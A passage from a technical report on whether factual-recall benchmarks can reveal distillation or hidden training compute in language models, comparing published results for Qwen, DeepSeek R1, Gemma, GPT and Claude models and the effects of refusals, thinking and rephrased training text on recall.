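In *Follow the Path*, Zhang, Bjerva and Biswas (2025) came closer to such an experiment. They fine-tuned eight models themselves, ranging from 360 million to 32 billion parameters. Their 3,400 traces came from two larger reasoning models answering multi-step factual questions, and they kept only traces with correct answers. SimpleQA scores rose in six models and fell in two. The largest gain was 1.4 points and the average was about half a point.

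Even this small gain probably didn't come from new facts. When Zhang and colleagues asked the unchanged original models to think step by step, scores also rose by an average of half a point. Reasoning before answering seems to help a model retrieve facts it already has. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) attributes this to the extra computation and to related facts the model writes down before answering, though invented facts make a correct answer less likely. A student that learned long reasoning from a teacher may therefore appear to have more facts than its control, unless the inspector also lets the control reason.

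### Why traces carry few facts

In logit distillation on ordinary text, the student and its control train on the same pages. If a page gives a town's founding year, both can learn it, and the teacher affects only how strongly the student does. In trace distillation, the student trains on text the teacher generated instead. A worked solution to a geometry problem does not mention when the town was founded, so the student cannot learn the year from it. The teacher may have learned millions of facts that never appear in its traces.

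A student's factual knowledge comes mostly from its own pretraining. Trace distillation can add facts that the teacher mentions, but one mention is usually not enough, because models store facts reliably only after many exposures. Zhang and colleagues also tested traces from a teacher that had been given verified facts relevant to each question. The extra facts hardly helped on SimpleQA, with an average gain of 0.1 points across the eight models and losses at 7 and 32 billion parameters. Few of the facts in the traces would have been ones that SimpleQA tests.

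This depends on the text developers usually choose, and a developer who wanted to transfer facts could choose different text. Suppose a teacher with 300 billion parameters restates a million rare facts 100 times each, in sentences of 30 tokens, for a total of 3 billion tokens. Writing them takes 2 × (300 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁹) = 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, and training a 30-billion-parameter student on them takes another 5.4 × 10²⁰. Together, that is less than 1% of the 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP needed to train the student on 2 trillion tokens. Compute is clearly not the obstacle, though it is uncertain whether 100 exposures would be enough at this stage.

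Fine-tuning on new facts could also damage older knowledge. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) reports that models that learned new facts this way lost about 15 points of accuracy because they missed questions they had previously answered correctly. Fine-tuning without new facts did not cause this loss. The loss fell to about 2 points when training kept each model close to its earlier predictions, a form of distillation in which the model is its own teacher. Distillation can therefore protect factual recall as well as slow it down.

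A student may also learn its teacher's mistakes. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) found that models become more likely to recall false facts they produced during training, even ones they retracted later in the same text. The study did not involve a separate teacher, but if the same happens with a teacher's traces, a student could learn false facts from a trace whose final answer is correct.

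### When distillation saves compute

A developer has little reason to distil unless it takes less compute than training the student for longer. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) fitted formulas that predict a student's performance from the compute spent on the student and on the teacher. If a suitable teacher already exists, or if it will serve many students, distillation beats ordinary training up to a compute budget that grows with the student's size. If the developer has to train a teacher for a single student, ordinary training is usually the better use of the compute.

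In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, Lu and Liu (2026) trained a student with 1.7 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, using logit distillation with each of 24 teachers. They compared the results with a control that read the same text in the same order without a teacher. The control averaged 40.1% on 15 tests of knowledge and reasoning. The best teacher was the same size as the student but had read 300 billion tokens. It raised the student's average to roughly 41.8%, a relative improvement of 4.3% over the control. A model of the same size trained without a teacher reached 41.9% after 80 billion tokens, so the best teacher helped about as much as 60% more training text.

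That saving is useful if the teacher already exists. But this teacher took six times the student's training compute and scored 43.2% itself. A developer who trained the teacher only to produce one student of the same size would have done better to release the teacher.

Larger teachers did not always help more. An 8-billion-parameter teacher trained on 300 billion tokens gave a 2.8% improvement, and a teacher that matched the student in size and training tokens still gave 1.5%. He and colleagues likewise got better reasoning from the 7-billion-parameter teacher than from the larger one. So even if an inspector could prove distillation, they could not tell from the student's scores how large the teacher was. Lu and Liu did not test open-ended factual recall, so their results can't confirm the gains in pretraining that He and colleagues reported.

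The saving can be much larger for reasoning alone. The control in He and colleagues' experiment reached its final reasoning score after 60 billion tokens of mid-training. With the 7-billion-parameter teacher, the student passed that score within 5 billion tokens under forward distillation and 2.5 billion under the switching method, a twelfth and a twenty-fourth of the text. For each token, running the teacher takes about 2 × 7 billion operations and training the student takes about 6 × 1.5 billion, so distillation uses roughly 2.6 times the compute of ordinary training on the same text. Even so, the student matched the control's reasoning with about a fifth to a ninth of the compute, not counting the teacher's training.

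For factual recall, the same student needed more text than the control. Estimating its mid-training compute from its mathematics scores would therefore give several times the real amount, while estimating it from recall would give slightly less than the real amount, as the hypothesis predicts. Ordinary mid-training on 60 billion tokens takes only 1.5% of the compute used for the student's first 4 trillion tokens, and adding the teacher's predictions brings this to about 4%, so total training compute barely changes.

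### How large is the factual deficit at a fixed size?

The best-controlled estimate of the recall deficit in distilled students is He and colleagues' 1.3 to 1.8 points before post-training. After post-training, the deficit nearly disappeared or reversed. A deficit of 1.3 to 1.8 points is far too small to detect in a single suspect model, because the 90% band of about 8 points on either side of IKP's size line corresponds to a standard deviation of nearly 5 points. If a 1.8-point deficit carried over to that test, an inspector would need about 30 distilled students to distinguish their average from normal recall. This number is only a rough guide because points on different tests aren't equivalent.

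Yao and colleagues found larger deficits in released students, but only one was large enough to stand out against that much variation. These deficits are also less reliable evidence of distillation, since some models trained only with reinforcement learning lost more. How any of this changes with scale is uncertain, because the students in He and colleagues' controlled experiments had at most 1.5 billion parameters.

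An inspector should therefore expect a distilled student to recall roughly a normal number of facts for its size. Unusually low recall is only weak evidence of distillation, and an inspector can suspect distillation without it. High recall does not rule out a teacher either, because moderate distillation in pretraining raised recall above the control. But no effect in these experiments was nearly large enough to make a model look five times its size, as DeepSeek V4 Flash does.

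## Case comparisons of models whose training is documented

The best-controlled distillation experiments used students with fewer than 2 billion parameters, but developers' own reports cover larger models. Two of these reports each describe a pair of models that started from the same weights, one trained to reason better through reinforcement learning and the other through distillation. If a test of factual recall could distinguish the models in such a pair, it might also distinguish a distilled model from one with hidden reinforcement learning.

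The table gives scores in percent. A dash means that the report gives no figure.

| Model | Documented training after pretraining | Parameters | Training tokens | SimpleQA | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Zero | Reinforcement learning | 32B | – | – | 55.0 | 47.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Trace distillation from R1 | 32B | – | – | 62.1 | 72.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, version A | Trace distillation, then reinforcement learning | 8B | 36T | – | 61.3 | 67.6 |
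| Qwen3-8B, version B | Trace distillation, then logit distillation | 8B | 36T | – | 63.3 | 74.4 |
| DeepSeek V3 | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 671B | 14.8T | 24.9 | 59.1 | 39.2 |
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning | 671B | 14.8T | 30.3 | 75.8 | 77.9 |
| R1 | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, twice each | 671B | 14.8T | 30.1 | 71.5 | 79.8 |
| GPT-4o | – | – | – | 38.2 | 49.9 | 9.3 |
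| o1-mini | – | – | – | 7.0 | 60.0 | 63.6 |
| o1 | – | – | – | 47.0 | 75.7 | 79.2 |

AIME is a mathematics competition for American high-school students, with 30 problems a year. The Qwen3 scores come from Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) and all the others from DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Both developers averaged AIME scores over 64 attempts per problem. On GPQA Diamond, DeepSeek used 64 attempts and Alibaba used 10. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's publications because it had trouble accessing the model from mainland China.

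### Reinforcement learning and distillation from the same weights

DeepSeek built two 32-billion-parameter models from the base version of Qwen2.5-32B. It trained the first with reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science problems for more than 10,000 steps, and fine-tuned the second on 800,000 samples generated with R1, for two or three passes. The second, distilled model did better on every test reported for both, by 26 points on AIME, 17 on the programming test LiveCodeBench, 7 on GPQA Diamond and 3 on MATH-500. DeepSeek concluded that distillation works better for small models, and that reinforcement learning at this size takes enormous compute and may still not match distillation.

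All of these tests measure reasoning, so they don't show whether the two models differ in factual recall. The scores also don't show whether a model was trained by distillation or reinforcement learning. This run of reinforcement learning produced an AIME score near 50% at 32 billion parameters, and DeepSeek's 8-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 scored a similar 50.4%.

Alibaba's pair of models is a closer test of the factual question. Alibaba first fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on text from larger Qwen3 models, then trained two versions from that checkpoint, one with reinforcement learning and the other with on-policy distillation. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers, and training moves its probabilities for each token toward those of a larger teacher. This second stage used only mathematics and code for both versions.

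| | Starting checkpoint | After reinforcement learning | After on-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 55.0 | 67.6 | 74.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 42.8 | 55.5 | 65.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 42.0 | 52.9 | 60.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.6 | 61.3 | 63.3 |
| MMLU-Redux | 86.4 | 86.9 | 88.3 |
| GPU hours | – | 17,920 | 1,800 |

Distillation gave better results on every test using a tenth of the GPU hours. The report doesn't specify whether the 1,800 hours include running the teacher.

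MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, is the only broad-knowledge test here. Scores on it rose by 0.5 points under reinforcement learning and by 1.9 under distillation, whereas an inspector looking for a factual deficit would expect the distilled model to score lower. The distilled model's larger gain probably reflects better reasoning, as with the MMLU gains in He and colleagues' experiment, since neither version trained on factual questions. MMLU-Redux therefore doesn't usefully distinguish the two training routes, and the report gives no closed-book score that might.

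The comparison also lacks a model trained without a teacher. The version trained with reinforcement learning had already learned from a teacher, so any factual damage from trace distillation would be present in both versions.

The share of problems a model solves at least once in many attempts might also help an inspector tell distillation from reinforcement learning. Alibaba reports that distillation raised this share, measured over 64 attempts, from 90.0% to 93.3% on AIME 2024 and from 83.3% to 86.7% on AIME 2025, while reinforcement learning left both figures unchanged. This would fit the idea that reinforcement learning makes a model more reliable at what it can already do, while a teacher adds new methods. But each year's AIME has 30 problems, so each gain is one problem.

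### Broad knowledge across the Qwen3 family

The rest of the Qwen3 family allows a rougher comparison. Alibaba put its two flagship models, with 32 and 235 billion parameters, through a four-stage process that included two rounds of reinforcement learning, and distilled the six smaller models from the larger ones. All eight have scores from before and after these steps on INCLUDE, a test of regional knowledge in 44 languages. The flagships gained 5.8 and 5.2 points over their base versions, and the distilled models gained between 1.6 and 8.4.

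The ranges overlap, so an inspector could not tell from the gain which kind of training a model had. The comparison is rough because the distilled models are smaller and Alibaba tested the finished models on only a tenth of the questions. Still, it suggests that a model can improve by several points on a knowledge test after either kind of training.

*Data Recipes for Reasoning Models*, a study of how to choose text for trace distillation, also shows how similar reasoning scores can be with and without reinforcement learning after distillation. The study fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 1.2 million answers from QwQ-32B, an Alibaba reasoning model, and used no reinforcement learning. The resulting model scored 69.0% on AIME 2024 and 53.7% on GPQA Diamond. Two other 7-billion-parameter models, made by applying reinforcement learning to a model distilled from R1, scored 71.0%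 and 68.3% on AIME and 52.9% and 50.2% on GPQA Diamond, respectively.

The study also shows that the same model can score very differently in different reports. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student of R1 scored 33.2% on GPQA Diamond in the study but 49.1% in DeepSeek's own tests. This 16-point gap is more than twice the difference between the scores of DeepSeek's two 32-billion-parameter models, so an inspector would have to run the suspect model and its comparison models under identical conditions.

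### How much compute the reinforcement learning took

These reports also help estimate how much compute a developer would have to hide. DeepSeek used about 101,000 GPU hours to train R1-Zero, and AIME accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during that training. Its H800 chips have a peak speed of roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision. If they had run at that peak throughout, the training would have used 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP. Pretraining used about 6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, counting the 37 billion parameters the model uses for each token. So the reinforcement learning used at most about a ninth of the pretraining compute, and probably much less, since chips rarely run near their peak.

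The share was smaller for Alibaba's 8-billion-parameter model. If the chips were comparable, 17,920 GPU hours would be at most 6.5 × 10²² FLOP, less than 4% of the 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP needed to train a model of that size on 36 trillion tokens.

A developer could therefore hide a run that greatly raised a model's mathematics scores and still have declared about 90% of the compute. An inspector who inferred a lot of hidden compute from the reasoning gain alone would be wrong in both cases. However, these figures are from early 2025, when Alibaba wrote that it planned to spend more compute on reinforcement learning.

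### Students compared with ordinary versions of the same base

Some students of R1 share a base model with an ordinary assistant, and comparing the two gives better evidence on broad knowledge. DeepSeek's report names each student's base model, and Alibaba's report gives scores for both versions. Each cell below lists the assistant's score first and the student's second.

| Base model | INCLUDE | C-Eval | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2024 |
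|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 67.5 → 68.0 | 80.6 → 82.2 | 49.5 → 62.1 | 18.8 → 72.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 63.5 → 59.7 | 78.0 → 78.1 | 45.5 → 59.1 | 15.2 → 69.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.0 → 34.5 | 52.0 → 50.4 | 32.8 → 49.0 | 6.3 → 50.4 |

The students scored 44 to 55 points higher than the ordinary assistants on AIME and 13 to 16 points higher on GPQA Diamond. C-Eval, a multiple-choice test in Chinese, is one of the two knowledge tests. On these two tests, five of the six differences are smaller than 2 points, and in the sixth the student scored 3.8 points lower. These results match what the hypothesis predicts for distilled students, in models much larger than those in the controlled experiments.

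Unlike the ordinary assistants, the students reason at length before they answer, which could hide a factual loss and would explain some of the gain on GPQA Diamond. Multiple-choice tests can also miss losses like those Yao and colleagues found on SimpleQA.

Reinforcement learning can produce almost the same pattern. QwQ-32B has the same number of parameters as the largest Qwen student in the table, but Alibaba trained it mainly with reinforcement learning. In Alibaba's tests it scored 69.7% on INCLUDE, 88.4% on C-Eval, 65.6% on GPQA Diamond and 79.5% on AIME 2024. Its AIME score was 61 points higher than that of the ordinary Qwen2.5-32B assistant, and its INCLUDE score was 2 points higher. QwQ-32B differed notably from the distilled model only on C-Eval, where it led by 6 points. C-Eval is a Chinese-language test and may well favour a model that Alibaba itself tuned, so this lead is weak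 evidence about whether a model learned from a teacher.

Comparing a distilled model with the wrong base can show a factual deficit that distillation didn't cause. DeepSeek built its 1.5-billion-parameter student on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a version specialised in mathematics, which may have contained much less knowledge of other subjects before it was trained on R1's text. The student scored 27.1% on C-Eval, while Alibaba's ordinary assistant of the same size scored 53.3%. An inspector who knew only the student's size would probably attribute that gap to distillation.

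### Distilled models and the size line

In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, the two models distilled from R1 recall roughly as many facts as their sizes predict. The 70-billion-parameter model is 3.7 points above the size line and the 32-billion-parameter model is 4.6 points below it, both well inside the 90% band.

The base model explains the larger student's position. DeepSeek fine-tuned that student from Llama 3.3 70B, which was already 3.3 points above the line. The survey doesn't include the smaller student's base model, Qwen2.5-32B. The closest relative it includes is the later Qwen 3 32B, which is 1.5 points below the line. The smaller student could have inherited much of its shortfall from its base model.

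Distilled models don't consistently fall below the size line, at least in this sample of two. If an inspector knows the base model, that model's recall is a much better baseline than the size line, because it already reflects the pretraining text.

#### Gemma 3

Trace distillation comes after pretraining, but Google used logit distillation to pretrain its Gemma 3 models. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* compares the Gemma 3 base models with Qwen2.5 models of about the same size.

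| Base model | INCLUDE | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.9 | 78.7 | 51.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64.4 | 83.3 | 57.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 63.3 | 73.9 | 44.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 60.3 | 79.7 | 55.6 |

Gemma scored higher on regional knowledge (INCLUDE) and lower on mathematics, the reverse of what an inspector would expect from a distilled model. It also scored lower on MMLU, so the two knowledge tests rank the models differently. The simplest explanation is that Gemma was trained on more text in the 44 languages INCLUDE covers, which would raise its score with or without distillation.

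The profile changed again after post-training. The assistant version of Gemma 3 27B still led the Qwen2.5-32B assistant on INCLUDE (71.4% to 67.5%), but now also led on AIME 2024 (32.6% to 18.8%). Alibaba chose these tests and published the comparison to promote its own models. Even so, readers probably could not have recognised Gemma's teacher from these scores. That fits the experiments by He and colleagues, in which moderate distillation during pretraining improved both recall and reasoning.

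### Recall at different stages of R1's training

R1 and its intermediate versions show how much SimpleQA scores can change when model size and pretraining stay the same. DeepSeek fine-tuned V3's base model on a few thousand worked examples, and the resulting model scored 17.8%. Reinforcement learning raised this to 28.2%. DeepSeek then went back to the base model and fine-tuned it on a larger mixture of reasoning and other text, and this version scored 24.9%. Another round of reinforcement learning produced the final R1, which scored 30.1%. R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model, scored 30.3%.

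The gains of 10.4 and 5.2 points are far larger than SimpleQA's sampling error. The model is unlikely to have learned this many rare facts from reinforcement learning that consisted mostly of mathematics, code and logic problems. More plausibly, it became better at retrieving facts it had learned in pretraining, or more willing to answer. The pattern was less clear on a Chinese counterpart to SimpleQA, where scores rose by 5.4 points in the first round of reinforcement learning and fell by 3.2 in the second.

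This suggests another explanation for the SimpleQA losses that Yao and colleagues found in students of R1. DeepSeek fine-tuned its students but left out reinforcement learning, which it said could have improved them substantially. R1 itself scored 5 points lower at the equivalent stage than it did when finished. The students' deficit might therefore come from stopping after fine-tuning, and a developer who added reinforcement learning might remove it.

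Hidden reinforcement learning could then raise a factual score without any hidden pretraining. An inspector who saw SimpleQA rise by 5 or 10 points between two versions of a model should not conclude that the developer had trained it on more text.

### Closed models with strong reasoning and weak recall

Of the models in the first table, o1-mini has the largest gap between reasoning skill and factual recall. It scored 54 points higher than GPT-4o on AIME and 10 points higher on GPQA Diamond, but answered only 7.0% of SimpleQA questions correctly, compared with GPT-4o's 38.2%. These scores are what we would expect from o1-mini, a small model with a lot of reasoning training. They cannot be used to determine whether that training included text generated by a teacher model.

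The larger o1 scored 47.0% on SimpleQA and 79.2% on AIME 2024, beating GPT-4o on both. A model with strong reasoning training therefore doesn't necessarily have weak recall. The IKP scores of two later OpenAI models support this. The reasoning model o3 scored 76.9%, about the same as the 77.2% scored by GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason at length before answering.

Whether a model's scores resemble those of a distilled student also depends on the factual test. DeepSeek V3 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4o on AIME but 13 points lower on SimpleQA, even though OpenAI had chosen SimpleQA questions that were hard for its own models. Those two scores alone might suggest that V3 was distilled. On two other factual tests, V3 led GPT-4o, by 68.0% to 58.7% on the Chinese counterpart to SimpleQA and by 68.8% to 65.4% on IKP. The SimpleQA gap probably reflects which facts each developer's training text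 covered more than how many facts each model stored.

#### Models released in 2026

For the leading closed models of 2026, the public record is mostly what developers say each product is for. OpenAI sells "Pro" versions of several GPT-5 models for harder problems. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, GPT-5.5 Pro scored only 0.9 points higher than GPT-5.5. The gain was 1.2 points for GPT-5 and 0.8 for GPT-5.2, but 5.5 for GPT-5.4. Li explains the generally small gains by suggesting that the Pro versions have stronger post-training and longer reasoning, which would improve problem-solving without adding facts. If he is right, these are further cases in which extra compute leaves recall almost unchanged. But he infers this from what the products are for, not from training records, and the GPT-5.4 result doesn't fit well.

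Anthropic's Claude Opus models show how a drop in factual recall could be mistaken for evidence of distillation. Without extended reasoning, IKP accuracy fell from 73.5% for Opus 4.6 to 67.6% for Opus 4.7 and 61.9% for Opus 4.8. On the size line, this corresponds to a drop from about 1.3 trillion parameters to 236 billion. Li thinks accuracy fell mainly because the later versions refuse more questions, though a smaller model distilled from its predecessor would produce a similar decline.

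An earlier update to the same series is better documented. Anthropic described Opus 4.1 as a post-training update of Opus 4, so the two should share their pretraining. Without extended reasoning, IKP accuracy rose from 51.1% for Opus 4 to about 56% for Opus 4.1. With extended reasoning, Opus 4.1 reached 70.7%. These scores correspond to size estimates of roughly 50, 100 and 850 billion parameters. Because the estimates differ seventeenfold between models that should share their pretraining, an inspector should check refusals and reasoning settings before comparing closed models.

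### Undisclosed teachers and leaked questions

Even when a developer documents training in detail, we cannot be sure that the model had no teacher. DeepSeek says that it pretrained V3 on ordinary web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add synthetic text. But it also found that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, from which V3 may have learned indirectly. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning had no teacher, but it started from V3's base model, which may have had several during pretraining. Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter flagship also learned partly from a teacher, since Alibaba fine-tuned it on a small set of solutions written by QwQ-32B before its reinforcement learning.

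DeepSeek tried to rule out this kind of exposure by applying reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model. The trained model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary assistant version of Qwen2-Math-7B. So reinforcement learning can improve reasoning without long traces from a teacher. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student of R1 scored 55.5%, but it used a newer base model, and DeepSeek published no factual scores for either model.

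Leaked test questions are another problem. DeepSeek removed any training text that shared a run of ten tokens with a test question or its solution, which eliminated about six million documents in mathematics alone. It acknowledges that this filter misses paraphrases and that tests published before 2024 may have leaked. SimpleQA appeared in October 2024, after V3's knowledge cutoff of July 2024, so its questions are unlikely to have been in V3's pretraining data. Newer models don't have that protection. A large model could learn all 4,326 answers using very little of its capacity, which would raise its factual score without hidden pretraining or a teacher model. An inspector would do better to write new questions about obscure facts and keep them private.

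## Experiments that change factual recall without changing scale

Factors other than leaked questions can also change a model's factual score without changing its size. Some lower recall and can make an ordinary model look distilled. Others raise it and might lead an inspector to suspect hidden pretraining that didn't happen.

### Refusals and guesses

Refusals can greatly change a model's apparent size. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the tier 5 questions, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 15%. Sonnet 4 scored 21.5 points lower overall. On the size line, the two models' overall scores correspond to about 50 billion and 1.1 trillion parameters, respectively.

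The scores can't show whether Sonnet 4 retains the facts that 3.7 Sonnet recalled, because a refusal earns zero whether or not the model has stored the answer. Sonnet 4 answered at most 15% of tier 5 correctly. It may have stored no more of the tier than that, or nearly all of it if it retains the answers to every question it refused. The older model's answers don't narrow this range, because Anthropic has not said whether the two models share weights or are the same size. A smaller successor trained to refuse when it lacks an answer would refuse many of the same questions. Li also says that the older model's answers make retained knowledge plausible but don't prove it. Accuracy on the questions Sonnet 4 did answer wouldn't settle this either, because a cautious model answers the questions it is most likely to get right.

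When models fail a question, they differ greatly in how often they give a wrong answer rather than refuse. Li calculated that, in the three hardest tiers, wrong answers made up 98% to 99% of failures for GPT-4.1 and its mini version, but only 3% to 4% for the smallest GPT-5 models. Claude models averaged 11%.

The wording of the questions probably contributes. Every IKP question about a computer scientist includes an instruction to say so if the model doesn't know the person, and these questions make up half of tier 5. An inspector could repeat them and ask for a best guess instead. Any correct answers beyond what guessing would produce must come from facts the model had stored but withheld. Li lists recovering refused answers as an open problem, so nobody knows how much of Sonnet 4's deficit would disappear.

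Guessing has the opposite effect, though usually a smaller one. A blind guess at a founding year is almost always wrong, but a model earns half a point for naming a computer scientist's subfield, and 62 of the 345 computer scientists in the test work on computer security. A model that always answered "computer security" would score about 9% on these questions without recognising anyone. An inspector who asks for guesses should therefore drop the half points.

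Another rough check is to rescore the answers with a penalty for wrong ones, which nearly tripled the size estimate for Claude Opus 4.7. The penalty lowers the scores of open-weight models that guess a lot, so the score of a model that refuses now corresponds to a larger size. It doesn't reveal any answers the model withheld. A big change shows that the estimate depends on how the model handles uncertainty, but it doesn't show which estimate is right.

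### Stored facts that a question doesn't reach

A model can also try to answer and fail even though it has stored the fact. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, 2026) tested for this with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They gave each model the text that precedes a fact on its page, typically about 100 words, and had it either complete the sentence or answer a question about the missing detail. A model that usually succeeded on at least one of these tasks counted as having encoded the fact.

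The researchers then asked about the fact without the surrounding text. For example, they might ask where the band Oasis played its first gig and, in reverse, which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model counted as knowing a fact only if it usually answered all four versions of the question correctly, two in each direction.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but without thinking (reasoning at length before answering) they failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third. Refusals don't explain this, because Calderon and colleagues left them out of the scores, and fewer than 5% of responses were refusals or otherwise impossible to grade.

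Recall failures were most common for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of facts from the least-visited fifth of pages and 99.5% from the most-visited fifth. Of the facts it had encoded, it could directly recall 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones. A test of rare facts therefore measures how well a model recalls what it has stored as well as how much it has stored, so two models that had stored the same facts could get different scores.

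These figures probably overstate the problem for a test like IKP. A model that answered three of the four versions correctly still counted as failing, whereas IKP tests each fact once and mostly in the easier direction. On direct questions alone, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had encoded. The context may also have helped some models infer an answer they had not stored, although the researchers tried to choose details that were hard to guess.

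How well a model completes the original text may be a better measure of its size than how well it answers questions. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that a model had encoded rose from 15% at 1 billion parameters to 77% at 27 billion. The strongest models already encode nearly all of these facts, so to tell them apart an inspector would need passages about more obscure subjects, taken from pages that the developer probably used in training.

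### Thinking before answering

Thinking raised accuracy on IKP by an average of 2.3 points, enough to make a model look about 1.4 times as large, but the effect varied widely. Accuracy rose in only 18 of the 30 models that Li tested with and without thinking. DeepSeek V4 Pro gained 17.3 points, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 11.0 points and looked a fifth as large. Li attributes most of the losses to models refusing more often when they think.

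The gains were largest in tiers 3 and 4 and disappeared in tier 7, as we would expect if thinking helps a model find stored facts but can't supply missing ones. Calderon and colleagues likewise found that, in models trained to reason, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a model had encoded but couldn't recall directly, but at most about 20% of those it had not encoded.

Part of the benefit of reasoning doesn't depend on what the model writes. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the phrase "Let me think", repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy on a corrected subset of SimpleQA rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2%, presumably because the extra tokens gave the model more computation before it had to answer. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose with more filler up to about 2,000 tokens and then fell. Real reasoning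 helped more than filler of any length.

These comparisons give better evidence of what a model has stored than comparing the two Claude Sonnets does, because the weights stay the same. If a model answers correctly with thinking but not without it, the fact was probably already in the parameters, unless the model inferred the answer or guessed it by luck. The comparisons also support the view that R1's SimpleQA gains during reinforcement learning came mostly from better retrieval. Since thinking can raise or lower a score, an inspector should test every model in both modes and compare scores from the same mode.

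### Text that repeats facts in many forms

The training text can affect recall more than any of the factors above. *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (Lin, Berges and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B on the 3,449 SimpleQA questions that have a Wikipedia page as a source, then trained it further on those pages. The model answered 7.4% of the questions correctly before this training and 15.9% after training on the unchanged pages repeatedly. Training on paraphrases instead gave 25.7%, and training on generated questions and answers gave 47.9%.

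Their own method, Active Reading, did best. A model reads a page and proposes ways to study it, such as putting events on a timeline or linking a new fact to a familiar one. It then writes new text using each strategy. After training on about 4 billion words of this text, the 8-billion-parameter model answered 66.3% of the questions correctly, about the same as the original model when it was given the source page (65.9%).

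The small model scored slightly higher when trained on text it had written itself than on text from a 70-billion-parameter Llama, which gave 62.3%, so it did not need a better teacher. Lin and colleagues think the gain comes from the variety of the text. The number of answers in the text doesn't seem to explain it, because the generated questions covered even more of the answers than Active Reading did.

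This fits Li's finding that recall depends on how often training text states the particular fact. After he accounted for how widely known the subjects were, models gave the founding years of journals correctly about 20 percentage points more often than expected, and those of towns and other places 31 points less often. Bibliographies repeat details about journals, while a town's founding date may appear only in the history section of its Wikipedia page. Active Reading gives rare facts some of the repetition that details about journals already get.

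#### A small model with a large model's score

Lin and colleagues then applied the method to all 6 million Wikipedia articles. They generated 1 trillion tokens, mixed them with 1 trillion tokens of ordinary text and trained for four passes. The table compares the resulting model, WikiExpert, with several others by the percentage of questions each answered correctly.

| Model | Parameters | SimpleQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
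|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8B | 7.3 | 29.0 | 64.3 |
| WikiExpert | 8B | 23.5 | 31.2 | 68.5 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 72B | 9.1 | 33.2 | 71.9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405B | 17.1 | 41.5 | 82.7 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 671B | 24.9 | 40.0 | 82.9 |

An inspector who used only SimpleQA might think that WikiExpert had several hundred billion parameters, but it scored below Qwen2.5 72B on the other two tests. An inspector who sees that disagreement should suspect the training text before suspecting a larger model. About 80% of SimpleQA's questions have a source on Wikipedia, so a model trained this intensively on Wikipedia has an advantage. Natural Questions also draws on Wikipedia, but it covers facts that people ask about more often, which the original Llama had presumably seen many times already.

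#### Do facts compress after all?

This result doesn't refute the claim that facts are incompressible. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold about 16 billion bits. That is roughly 2,700 bits for each Wikipedia article, enough for nearly 300 founding years per article if the model stored nothing else. The answers to 3,449 questions would take up a tiny fraction of this capacity. Llama 3.1 8B still had room for these facts, and Active Reading taught it facts that ordinary training had left out.

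Methods like Active Reading weaken the inference from recall to size. A model that recalls many facts must have enough parameters to hold them, so recall sets a minimum size. The size line treats recall as an estimate of size, which works only as long as developers all use a similar share of their models' capacity. Li found little or no rise in recall among open-weight models of a given size, so developers apparently did this until mid-2026. If methods like Active Reading spread, newer models should recall more than the line predicts for their size.

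WikiExpert's extra training on 8 trillion tokens also took a lot of compute, about 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (8 × 10¹²) = 3.8 × 10²³ FLOP, slightly more than training a 30-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens. If a developer left this training out of a declaration, high recall would be evidence of the hidden pretraining, but an inspector who inferred a larger model from it would be wrong. One pass over the 4 billion words in the smaller, narrower experiment takes roughly 2.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a thousandth as much.

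Facts can also interfere with each other at this stage. When Lin and colleagues added other Wikipedia articles to the smaller experiment, accuracy on the original questions fell substantially, even though the full set was still less than 2% of Wikipedia. Recall recovered after they raised the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) thirtyfold and mixed in much more ordinary text, while keeping the number of training steps on the relevant pages the same. Two developers could therefore train a model on the same facts equally often and get different recall because of their training settings.

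### Text without names

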